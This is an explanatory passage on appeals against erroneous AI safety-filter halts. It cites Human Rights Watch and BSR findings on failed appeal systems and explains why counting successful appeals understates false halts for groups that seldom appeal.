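The visible notice Anthropic plans as a fix is only useful if people can then challenge a mistake. Human Rights Watch found more than 300 cases in which Facebook and Instagram users couldn't appeal because the appeal system malfunctioned. Meta also told the organisation that users outside the European Union couldn't appeal when it made their posts less visible. BSR had already found that wrongly imposed strikes stayed on the accounts of people who didn't appeal. A useful notice would name the rule and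 offer human review, but leave out the score and the words that triggered the halt, because those details would mainly help attackers.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of which groups a filter treats unfairly. Suppose a filter wrongly halts 100 requests from each of two groups. If one group appeals 20% of its halts and the other appeals 5%, and every appeal succeeds, the provider will count 20 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. People who don't write the provider's main language well, or who expect to lose, are probably among the least likely to appeal. To find their false halts, the provider has to review a random sample of halts from each group, including those nobody challenged.
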